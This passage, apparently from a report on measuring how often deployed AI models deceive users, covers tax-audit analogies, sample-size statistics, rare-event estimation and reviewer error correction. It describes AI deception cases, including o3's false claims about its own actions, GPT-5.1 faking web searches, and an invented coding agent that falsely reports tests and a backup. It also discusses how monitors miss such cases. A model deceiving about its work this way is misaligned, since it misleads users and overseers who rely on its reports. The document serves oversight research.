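*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pooled the random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013, which covered 105,167 taxpayers, including 12,003 from the top 1% by reported income. Examiners found that taxpayers had failed to report about 4% of their true income overall. The rate stayed around 4% to 5% through most of the income distribution but fell sharply within the top 0.1%, to less than 1% for the richest 0.01%. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that the richest Americans report their income the most honestly.

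To test that reading, Guyton and colleagues studied taxpayers who had disclosed hidden offshore assets during enforcement campaigns between 2009 and 2012. The very richest were heavily overrepresented in this group, yet random audits had almost always missed offshore evasion. Guyton and colleagues also used a small programme of random audits of S corporations, private businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income. Those audits found that about 20% of net business income went unreported, five times as much as examiners had detected when they audited the owners. The examiners had usually not checked whether the business itself had reported its income properly, especially when its structure was complex. As a result, up to half of the taxable income at the very top escaped comprehensive examination.

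Guyton and colleagues estimated how much these two kinds of evasion would add under cautious, middle and strong assumptions. Total unreported income rose by only 11% to 29%, but the top 1%'s share of it rose by 9 to 33 percentage points, from 11.4%. An audit can therefore estimate the total fairly well but be badly wrong about who is responsible. Similarly, an audit of AI traffic could estimate the overall rate of deception fairly well but attribute too much of it to clumsy cases.

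Their explanation is the cost of hiding income. If hiding it well enough to survive an audit costs a fixed $50,000 in lawyers and shell companies, someone who evades $5,000 in tax will not pay that, but someone who evades $5 million may. Rich taxpayers also face more audits, so they gain more from a method that would survive one. It is uncertain whether anything comparable holds for AI models, which don't have these expenses. A capable model may be able to hide a deception with little extra effort, in which case well-hidden deceptions would not be limited to the largest ones.

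Guyton and colleagues stress that the fault lay in the audit procedures of those years and not necessarily in random audits in general. The IRS had oversampled the rich, but examiners lacked the information, time or specialist training to find what those people had hidden. A larger sample would have made the estimate more precise without correcting for the evasion that examiners missed.

### Correcting targeted audits for selection

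Random audits are expensive and infrequent, while operational audits produce data steadily. Erard and Feinstein therefore developed a way to estimate misreporting from operational audits, with a statistical correction for how the IRS chose them.

The method uses data on both audited and unaudited returns. One equation uses information on the return, such as rental income, to predict whether the IRS will audit it. Other equations predict whether an audit would find misreporting and how much. Each equation has an error term for information missing from the data set, such as a letter or receipt that the classifier read but nobody recorded. Crucially, the model allows these error terms to be correlated. If classifiers are good at spotting signs of misreporting in unrecorded papers, audited returns will contain more misreporting than unaudited returns that look the same in the data set. The model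 estimates the correlation and lowers its predictions for the unaudited returns accordingly.

Erard applied this to estate tax returns filed in 1992, using a sample of 4,193 returns, of which the IRS had audited 1,374. Audited returns understated the tax by an average of $54,739. Applying that average to all 59,176 returns filed would give a total of about $3.2 billion. The corrected model gave $1.5 billion, or about $25,600 per return. Audited returns made up about 17% of all returns filed and accounted for 34% of the estimated gap.

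In a second test, on small businesses in Chicago, the model estimated that 22.3% of unaudited businesses in one group understated their revenue, slightly more than the 21.3% it predicted for audited ones. Erard's explanation is that the IRS selects returns for the total change in tax it expects, and the audited businesses in this group made up the difference by overstating their expenses. A targeted sample may therefore overrepresent one type of misreporting and slightly underrepresent another. Similarly, the flags from a monitor that looks for several kinds of bad behaviour could overrepresent sabotage and underrepresent lying.

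The correction assumes that the error terms follow a normal distribution and that the misreported amounts follow a particular skewed one. For estate tax overstatements, Erard also set one of the correlations to zero to keep the calculation manageable. These assumptions matter most for the unaudited returns, where data are missing. The model reproduced the results for audited returns well, but Erard acknowledges that he could not directly confirm its estimates for unaudited ones.

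The correction for operational audits also requires that some of the returns the IRS audits resemble ones it leaves alone. Tax data meet this requirement because the human classifiers who select returns use judgement, so they may choose only one of two returns that look alike in the database. AI monitors often flag transcripts by a fixed score, and a company that reviews only those transcripts can't use the correction because it has no such overlap.

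Erard suggests using the method alongside random audits. In a year with a random audit, analysts would compare the two estimates, calculate a correction factor, and apply it to operational data in the years between. This could suit an AI company that can run a large random audit only twice a year. However, the factor holds only while the selection process and the behaviour stay similar, and a new monitor or a new model could change either. The company would also need better records than the IRS kept. To account for what examiners miss, Erard would need to know which examiner handled each return and which items the examiner checked, including those that needed no correction. The database for the Chicago audits did not record the checked items. Logging who reviewed each transcript and which claims they checked takes little effort if the auditor starts on the first day.

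### How far the comparison with AI goes

Tool records resemble the reports that employers send to the IRS, because both allow a reviewer to check a claim against a source that the claimant did not write. After adjusting for undetected income, the IRS estimates that taxpayers misreport 1% of income when a third party both reports it and withholds tax, and 55% when there is little or no outside reporting. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) found a similar contrast in a Danish experiment, in which the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers. An earlier version of the paper gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that third parties reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so on these figures the remaining 5% accounted for nearly nine-tenths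 of the evasion.

Reports from employers and other third parties deter tax evasion as well as exposing it, because an employee, for example, knows that the tax office has already seen her salary. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, attributes the low rate of evasion in rich countries more to such reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat. Records seem to deter language models less, judging by the false claims OpenAI's o3 has made about its own actions. Auditors can expect tool records to help them detect false claims, but should therefore not assume that deception about recorded actions is rare.

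Penalties are a larger difference. A taxpayer who loses an audit owes money and may remember the experience for years. In the Danish study, Kleven and colleagues found that people reported substantially more income after an audit. The researchers also sent randomly chosen taxpayers letters threatening an audit, and the effect grew with the probability stated in the letter. Tax audits thus change the behaviour they measure, which is good for revenue but makes it harder to compare years. Reading an AI transcript cannot change what the model already did, and a deployed model usually will not know that anyone read it. The audit affects later behaviour only if the company acts on the result, for example by retraining the model. This makes the measurement cleaner, but a random audit does not deter deception by itself.

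Transcripts are also easier to audit than tax returns because auditors don't need anyone to cooperate. Some taxpayers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit never answer the audit notice, and examiners then typically disallow the whole credit. When the IRS estimates the tax gap, it treats that decision as the best estimate of the truth. When it estimates improper payments, it assumes that people who don't respond are about as compliant as similar people who do. This is partly why the agency publishes two different estimates for the same credit. AI auditors have to deal with missing logs, but they don't have to guess whether people who never responded were compliant.

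Audits of AI traffic have their greatest advantage over tax audits in measuring examiner skill. IRS officials told GAO that they cannot easily field-test their adjustment because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. Auditors of AI traffic can give one transcript to five reviewers without involving the user, and measure how often the reviewers disagree. Methods for correcting human and AI reviewers' errors can use these repeated reviews, whereas the IRS must infer differences in skill from examiners who worked on different returns. But neither approach reveals errors that all reviewers share. Five reviewers who all ignore the same kind of evidence will agree and be wrong, as the examiners who looked at business owners but not at their businesses probably would have been.

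Intent is hard to establish in both tax audits and transcript reviews. The tax gap includes honest mistakes, and GAO notes that the IRS lacks the data to separate them clearly from deliberate evasion. An auditor of AI deception must try to make that separation, because honest mistakes do not count as deception. The model's chain of thought may help, and tax examiners have no such record of what a taxpayer was thinking. But if the chain of thought is missing or unfaithful, the auditor can establish only that a statement was false.

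The IRS also has far more time than auditors of AI traffic would. Its data usually become available about three years after people file their returns, and it published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. For 2020 and 2021 it largely assumed that compliance rates had not changed, which is defensible because taxpayers' overall compliance rate has stayed between 82% and 85% since 2001. An AI company may replace a model within months, and its customers may start using the new one for different work, so auditors should finish while the model is still in service. They should not pool several models to enlarge the sample, as the IRS pools tax years, without checking that the models' rates of deception are similar.

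Misreporting is also common enough that tax audits find many cases. GAO estimates that about 65% of sole proprietors underreported their business income in 2014 and 2015, by an average of about $13,500. A random sample of 1,000 sole proprietors would contain around 650 cases. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain one on average, so AI auditors can't base their sample sizes on the IRS's.

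## How many transcripts rare deception requires

If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 will contain no deception. An auditor needs a larger sample to be fairly sure of seeing a case, and a much larger one to measure the rate or compare two models. The figures in this section assume that reviewers recognise every deceptive transcript and never mislabel an honest one. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the required samples are larger in practice.

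### Seeing one case, and seeing none

If the prevalence is p, a transcript drawn at random is free of deception with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent draws are all free of it is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one deceptive transcript = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, this gives 63% for a sample of 1,000 and 95% for a sample of 3,000.

The expected number of cases is n × p, which is easy to confuse with the chance of seeing at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each harmfully. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average, but about 37% of days would have none.

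An auditor who finds nothing still learns something. The 95% upper limit is the prevalence at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Hence

95% upper limit ≈ 3 / n

If a random sample of n transcripts contains no deception, the 95% upper confidence limit on the deception rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 3,000 transcripts gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, because a rate that high or higher would produce a clean sample at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being lower, since that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

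If reviewers in the earlier hypothetical audit had found no deception in the 5,000 unflagged transcripts, instead of five cases, the upper limit on the deception rate would have been 0.06%. There could still have been up to about 590 missed deceptions among all 990,000 unflagged transcripts.

### Estimating a rate and comparing two models

One case is enough to prove that a behaviour occurs, but not to estimate its prevalence precisely. If an auditor finds one case in 3,000 transcripts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the prevalence runs from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540.

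The precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of cases found. If the sample contains k cases, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k of the rate itself. For a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 20%, the auditor needs

1.96 / √k = 0.2, so k ≈ 96 cases

and therefore about 96/p transcripts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) suggests about a million samples for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. That would yield around ten cases, and with ten cases the interval runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, set a stricter standard when they needed reliable reference rates. They required at least 500 cases, which keeps the standard error below 5% of the rate, and so they generated 50 million responses to each prompt.

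Comparing two models means detecting a difference between two uncertain rates. If the auditor reviews n transcripts from each model and the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the observed difference is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

A test at the usual 5% significance level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the models are equal, requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. For the test to have 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference 80% of the time, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

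n per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To distinguish a deception rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000, an auditor needs about 470,000 transcripts per model. The auditor would then expect about 47 cases of deception from one model and 24 from the other.

| True rate | Transcripts for a 95% chance of one case | Transcripts to estimate the rate within ±20% | Transcripts per model to tell the rate from half of it |
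|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 96 million | 47 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 960 million | 470 million |

Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. At a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, confirming a 20% reduction takes about 3.5 million transcripts per model. With too few transcripts, an auditor will usually miss even a large improvement. Suppose a company's new safety measure halves the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and an auditor checks 10,000 transcripts from the model before the change and 10,000 from the model after it. The auditor would expect to find ten cases in the first sample and five in the second, and the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. If the company read "no significant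 difference" as "no difference", it would abandon a safety measure that works.

Running both models on the same conversation openings, as OpenAI did in its simulated deployments, can reduce the number of transcripts needed to compare them. In the best case, the worse model deceives on every opening where the better one does, and the comparison at 1 in 10,000 needs about 157,000 openings instead of 470,000 transcripts per model. The reduction is smaller if the two models deceive on different openings.

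### The threshold OpenAI set for new behaviours

This section has so far assumed that one case is enough for discovery. That is reasonable when reviewers know what they are looking for, but they may not recognise a single odd transcript among hundreds of thousands as a new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic above a certain rate. They preregistered the prediction, filing it and the rule for testing it before looking at the results.

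Their sample had about 700,000 conversations, and they assumed that their audit would discover any new type that occurred at least ten times. They also assumed that there were at most ten new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold. Dividing the 5% equally gives each type a 0.5% chance of being missed. The threshold is then the lowest rate θ that satisfies

probability of 9 or fewer cases in 700,000 draws at rate θ ≤ 0.05 / 10

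The sample would reliably contain at least ten cases of deception if the rate were 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000 transcripts, because it would then contain 20 cases on average. If the average were only ten, chance variation would leave the count below ten about 46% of the time.

The rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 233,000 for the same sample, nearly seven times lower. Most of the gap comes from requiring ten occurrences. If a single occurrence were enough, the threshold would fall from 20 expected cases to 5.3. The number of types allowed matters less, since raising it from ten to 100 would increase the threshold only to about 24 expected cases.

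The calculation's weakest assumption is that the audit always notices a new type of deception once it has occurred ten times. If the audit reliably noticed a new type only after 100 occurrences, the threshold would be about 128 expected cases, or 1 in 5,500. Williams and colleagues tested their audit on only one earlier behaviour, which was fairly common, and they describe this as limited evidence of its sensitivity.

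A behaviour with a rate just below the threshold could still occur many times a day. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. If 1 in 35,000 replies showed the behaviour, there would be about 70,000 cases a day.

The threshold also applies to each type separately, so ten types just below it could together affect 1 in 3,500 conversations. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the combined probability of all failure types not yet seen. It starts from the Good–Turing estimator from 1953, which ecologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they meet belongs to a new species. The estimator divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If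 700,000 transcripts contained seven failure types that each appeared once, the estimated chance that the next transcript shows a new type would be 7 in 700,000, or 1 in 100,000.

Li and colleagues add a bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it. An ordinary 95% limit does not, because a developer who recalculates it after every batch and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Roughly, their method tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets on each transcript that new types of failure are rarer than some rate u. If they are not, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. If the gambler reaches that point, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below u. In tests on records of real coding sessions, this method gave tighter bounds than methods based directly on Good–Turing.

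The basic version of the bound requires independent draws, correct labels and a consistent rule for deciding whether two failures are of the same type. That rule may be hard to choose for deception. A false claim to have run a test and a false claim to have read a file could count as one type or two, and the bound depends on the choice.

### Many transcripts from one user or run

An auditor who samples 3,000 agent runs and reviews 100 turns from each has 300,000 turns, but they are not independent. The design effect, introduced earlier as the loss of precision compared with a simple random sample, has a simple formula when every cluster (here, every run) contributes the same number of turns m:

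design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The correlation ρ measures how alike the turns within a run are. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than turns from different runs do, and 1 if deception affects either every turn in a run or none. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate upper limit if no case appears |
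|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

An auditor who finds no deceptive turns in a sample cannot tell whether such turns cluster, and so cannot tell which row applies. Unless earlier audits supply a value for ρ, the cautious choice is to apply the rule of three to the number of runs.

If the auditor draws transcripts one by one from the whole sampling frame, the formulas hold for the traffic in that frame, even if a few users produced most of the deception. But an auditor usually wants to draw conclusions about the model or about next month's traffic. Suppose 30 of the 47 cases in the comparison above came from one customer's nightly job. If that customer leaves, the rate will fall by nearly two-thirds although the model has not changed. Auditors should therefore report how many users and runs the cases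 came from, and calculate intervals for comparisons by resampling whole users instead of single transcripts.

### Why a clean sample says little about catastrophe

If a random sample of 300,000 transcripts contains no deception, the upper limit on the rate of deception is about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, ten million transcripts could contain up to about 100 deceptions. A company might accept 100 false claims to have checked a web page, but even one case of an agent wiping a customer's backups and reporting that they are intact would be serious.

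Williams and colleagues use the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing such a failure, and a 95% chance would require a sample of 30 million.

Weighting each case by the harm it does will not fix this. Suppose ten million transcripts contain 1,000 minor deceptions that do one unit of harm each, and one catastrophe that does a million units. The true total is 1,001,000. Nine in ten random samples of a million transcripts will miss the catastrophe and give an estimate of about 1,000. One in ten will include it, and scaling up by ten for the sampling rate will give an estimate of about 10 million. The estimate is unbiased, but no single audit comes close to the true total. An auditor could instead report an upper limit on harm, but that limit is 3/n, where n is the number of transcripts sampled,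 multiplied by the harm of the worst possible event, which nobody knows.

It probably makes more sense to select transcripts by what the model was able to do. If agents had permission to delete backups in only 20,000 of the ten million transcripts, a company could review all 20,000 and randomly sample the rest. Permissions come from the system's configuration, so this selection does not depend on a monitor flagging anything suspicious. It works only for kinds of damage that somebody has thought of, and only if the permission records are complete.

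### Skewing the sample and correcting for it

Sampling by risk score, as Pinterest does, reduces the number of items that must be reviewed to find rare cases, provided those cases look suspicious. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) reports that in an unweighted sample of 10,000 Pinterest items, each of the higher risk-score bands would contain fewer than 200. Weighting by the score put at least 7% of the sample in every band.

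A monitor does not make it easier to find the deceptive transcripts it misses. Suppose 100 of ten million transcripts are deceptive, and a monitor flags 100,000 transcripts, including 90 of the deceptive ones. An auditor would need to review only about 3,300 flagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding a deceptive one among them, compared with 300,000 transcripts in a simple random sample of all traffic. For the same chance of finding one of the ten the monitor missed, the auditor would need to review about three million unflagged transcripts, which is no fewer than without the monitor.

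Researchers have recently tried to get around this limit by skewing the model's output instead of the choice of transcripts. A company cannot repeat past users' conversations, but it can generate new responses to a prompt as often as it likes, or use a modified model that misbehaves more. These methods estimate how likely a model is to behave a certain way on a given prompt or set of prompts. They can supplement an audit of deployment traffic but do not replace it.

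#### Sampling from a worse model

Importance sampling draws responses from a substitute model that shows the behaviour more often, then corrects for the substitution. If the real model would produce response x with probability p(x) and the substitute with probability q(x), each harmful response counts as p(x)/q(x):

estimated probability = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x), where h(x) is 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise

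As with the survey weights described earlier, a response that the substitute produces 1,000 times too often counts as one-thousandth of a case.

Angell and colleagues made their substitutes by steering, or adding a vector to a model's internal activity to push it towards unsafe answers. They tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. Their method matched the estimates from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested it on invented facts and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which are closer to deception than unsafe answers are.

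The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that can detect the behaviour. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. They found that an estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to another. Rewording one request without changing its meaning raised the estimated probability of the behaviour in the model Phi-4 from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

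The substitute model may also produce only some forms of the behaviour, a problem that is harder to notice. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) identifies the challenge as amplifying the different routes to the event broadly and by similar factors. Suppose a model deceives on a prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000, half the time with a blunt lie and half with a subtle omission. The substitute tells blunt lies 1,000 times as often as the original model but makes subtle omissions no more often. In 500 samples it will produce about 25 blunt lies and, 97.5% of the time, no omissions. The estimate will then be about half the true probability, and nothing in the sample will show that omissions are missing. If one does appear, its weight of 1 will make the estimate about 20 times too high.

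Xun and colleagues tested how closely such substitutes reproduce a model's own rare behaviour. They collected a billion responses from a small model to 20 prompts and defined 21 tasks using simple text patterns, such as whether a response contains a profane word. No method reproduced the behaviour closely with little computation. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little computation, but the results remained far from the model's natural behaviour even with more. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples came closer, but required first finding those examples by ordinary sampling, which takes the computation these methods are meant to save. Deception is harder to define than profanity, so substitutes for natural deception will probably be even less accurate.

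#### Breaking a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of more common ones. For an event with a 1 in a million chance, a researcher might define six stages leading to it, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before. The researcher estimates each chance separately, continuing at each stage from copies of the samples that got furthest, and multiplies the six results. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied the method to the internal activity of tiny language models to estimate how often a model would output particular tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their version assumes that a fitted statistical model describes the normal pattern of that activity, and any mismatch biases the estimate.

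*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* describes a related approach that works on ordinary text. It keeps the original model but shifts sampling effort towards unfinished responses that look informative.

Splitting needs a score that shows when a sample is getting closer to the event. Xun and colleagues point out that most unwanted behaviours don't come with such a score. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. They add that researchers have to design a score carefully for each behaviour. A lie in the last sentence of an otherwise honest report may give no earlier sign.

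Stages are easier to define when an agent needs several actions to do harm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical bounds on the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. If a harmful act takes three steps, and the agent has a 1% chance of taking each step once it has completed the one before, the probability of the whole act is one in a million. Evaluators who can start runs just before each step could estimate the three probabilities from thousands of runs, instead of the tens of millions needed to estimate the probability of the whole act directly. But they would miss an agent that did the same harm through different steps.

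#### Extrapolating from cases that have not happened yet

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, pointed out that importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the behaviour, since the estimate is then zero. They instead fitted a statistical distribution to a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare output. On their small models, this beat random sampling but usually did worse than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu later found that the stronger version of this method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, because it treats parts of the activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated. They suggested that an auditor of catastrophic risks may prefer an overestimate.

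In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to forecast risk in a larger deployment. For each prompt they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. This probability can be 1% even if the one response an auditor saw was harmless. They then use the ten highest probabilities to fit a straight line, on a suitable logarithmic scale, showing how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts, and extend the line to the larger deployment. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

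Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten are good enough to warn a developer about a behaviour, but far too imprecise to compare two models. They also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test set. Most importantly, the forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. A random audit can help here because its prompts come from real use. An auditor could take 1,000 sampled transcripts that contain no deception, generate 100 new responses to each prompt, and see which prompts sometimes lead the model to deceive. The 100,000 responses would still come from only 1,000 prompts, so they could not reveal deception that depends on a kind of request missing from the sample.

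## How a sampled transcript is judged and how errors are corrected

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that reviewers make no mistakes. When deception is rare, reviewers who wrongly flag even a small share of honest transcripts can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Auditors can reduce these errors by reviewing carefully, and can correct for some of the rest if they have measured how often their reviewers are wrong.

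### Reviewing one transcript

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent to repair a payroll script. The agent reports that it fixed the bug, ran the full test suite with all 212 tests passing, and saved a backup of the old file. The reviewer, who may be a person or a language model, sees the messages, the tool records and the agent's chain of thought.

The reviewer first lists the claims that can be checked. OpenAI tested GPT-5's factual accuracy this way. One model listed every factual claim in a response, and a second instance of it checked the claims in batches of ten with a browsing tool, marking each one true, false or unsure. In an audit for deception, the most important claims are about the model's own work, so the reviewer checks them against the tool records. Here the records show an edit that does fix the bug, a test run that covered only 40 tests, and a backup command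 that returned an error, so one claim is true and two are false.

The reviewer also has to read the contents of each tool call. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A reviewer who checked only that a browser call existed would have accepted that the model had searched.

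Next, the reviewer decides whether each false claim is deception or a mistake. Suppose the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the full test suite would take too long and that the user would probably accept a shorter run. The claim about 212 tests is then deceptive. The chain of thought does not mention the failed backup, so the agent may have overlooked the error.

When a monitor finds nothing relevant in a chain of thought, the result is hard to interpret. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that omits the relevant information from reasoning that contains it in a form the monitor cannot understand. The paper also points out that some omissions are harmless. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a reader can still follow the reasoning.

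Even so, reading the chain of thought helps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that monitors with access to it were substantially more informative than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Williams and colleagues found a smaller effect when they used public chat data to forecast how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders could read the chain of thought and 3.1 when they could not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Auditors could measure the effect in their own traffic by asking reviewers for a provisional verdict before they open the chain of thought. This would also show how many cases the audit would miss if later models stopped writing readable reasoning.

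Some claims will remain uncertain, and reviewers need a separate verdict for them instead of marking them "honest". The auditor can then report the deception rate twice, first counting the uncertain transcripts as honest and then counting them as deceptive.

#### Grading severity and handing over to people

The monitor OpenAI used on GPT-5.5's coding work gives each case a category and a severity from 0 to 4. Reviewers need written examples for each level because severity depends on the circumstances. The false claim about the payroll tests matters little if a colleague will run the full suite anyway, but a lot if the script pays salaries that night. Borderline cases may be common. When OpenAI assembled real transcripts to test the monitor, it labelled 21 as severity 3 and another 63 as borderline.

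People are too slow to review every sampled transcript this way, so model graders usually grade them first. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort to grade known types of misbehaviour. For possible new types, their procedure included an independent judgement of whether the type was really new. In the GPT-5.5 review, people mainly read the transcripts that the monitor rated 3 or 4.

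If people read only the transcripts that a model grader rates highly, nobody checks its decisions to clear the rest. An audit should therefore also send people a random share of the cleared transcripts, without the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked a model judge against human labels, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict and so biased people towards it.

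When two reviewers disagree, a third can decide without knowing who gave which verdict. The auditor should keep the original verdicts, because they show how often each reviewer errs. Human reviewers also make mistakes. People agreed with OpenAI's factuality grader on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Inspecting only disagreements misses the mistakes that both reviewers make, so the third reviewer should also see some cases where the first two agreed.

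A high rate of overall agreement between reviewers means little when deception is rare, because two reviewers who called every transcript honest would agree every time. A more useful measure is how often the second reviewer agrees when the first has found deception.

### False alarms at low rates

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 transcripts is deceptive and that reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of honest transcripts deceptive. In 100,000 transcripts, they will raise about 100 false alarms for one true case. Even if they catch every deceptive transcript, only about 1% of the transcripts they flag will be deceptive, and the raw count of flags will overstate the rate of deception about a hundredfold.

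The general formula uses the prevalence p, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of honest transcripts that reviewers label deceptive:

precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Precision therefore depends on both the reviewers' skill and how common deception is. If 1 in 100 transcripts were deceptive, the same reviewers would have a precision of about 91%.

The simplest remedy is a second review of the roughly 101 flagged transcripts. If the second reviewer clears 99 of the 100 false alarms and confirms the true case, precision rises to 50%. A third review might remove the last false alarm. Repeated review works only if the later reviewers don't repeat the first one's mistakes. In the GPT-5.5 tests, for example, OpenAI suspects that its software for removing personal details from transcripts caused some to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts. A second reviewer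 who read the same altered text could easily make the same error.

Missed deceptions are harder to correct than false alarms because they could be anywhere in the 99,899 unflagged transcripts, while the false alarms are all among the 101 flagged ones.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who cannot reread every flagged transcript can adjust the total instead. The share of transcripts that reviewers label deceptive, a, consists of the true cases they catch and the honest transcripts they wrongly accuse:

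a = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Solving for the prevalence gives

p = (a − f) / (r − f)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and is common in medical statistics, corrects the measured rate of deception for reviewers' errors. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of transcripts labeled deceptive, then divides by the recall minus the false-alarm rate to allow for misses. If reviewers label 2% of transcripts deceptive, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the estimated prevalence is 1.5 / 79.5, or about 1.9%.

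The correction works only if recall exceeds the false-alarm rate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, because otherwise the reviewers do no better than guessing. The share labelled deceptive must also be at least as large as the false-alarm rate, or the estimate will be negative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of about 3.2%. When GPT-5.4 labelled a smaller share than that as similar, the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero. In an audit, such a zero would mean that any true cases could not be distinguished from false alarms, so it would not rule out deception.

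The error rates must be the same in the traffic as in the labelled set that the auditor used to measure them, and they must use the same unit as the rate being corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, measured its judge's recall at about 20%. That was the share of failure patterns the judge found, but the correction needed the share of faulty turns it found. The researchers therefore treated their corrected rates as rough illustrations. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so they had no rate to correct.

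Measuring the error rates takes many labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the false-alarm rate for one film catalogue rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Rare deception makes this much worse. If an auditor measures a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on m honest transcripts, its standard error is about

√(0.001 / m)

The auditor would need ten million transcripts known to be honest to reduce that to 1 in 100,000, which is as large as the true rate in the earlier example. At rates this low, the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot replace rereading the flagged transcripts.

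### When reviewers find nothing

The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the deception rate if n transcripts contain no deception. But reviewers with a recall of r identify a randomly drawn transcript as deceptive with probability p × r, ignoring false alarms. The chance that they find nothing in n transcripts is (1 − p × r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

95% upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × r)

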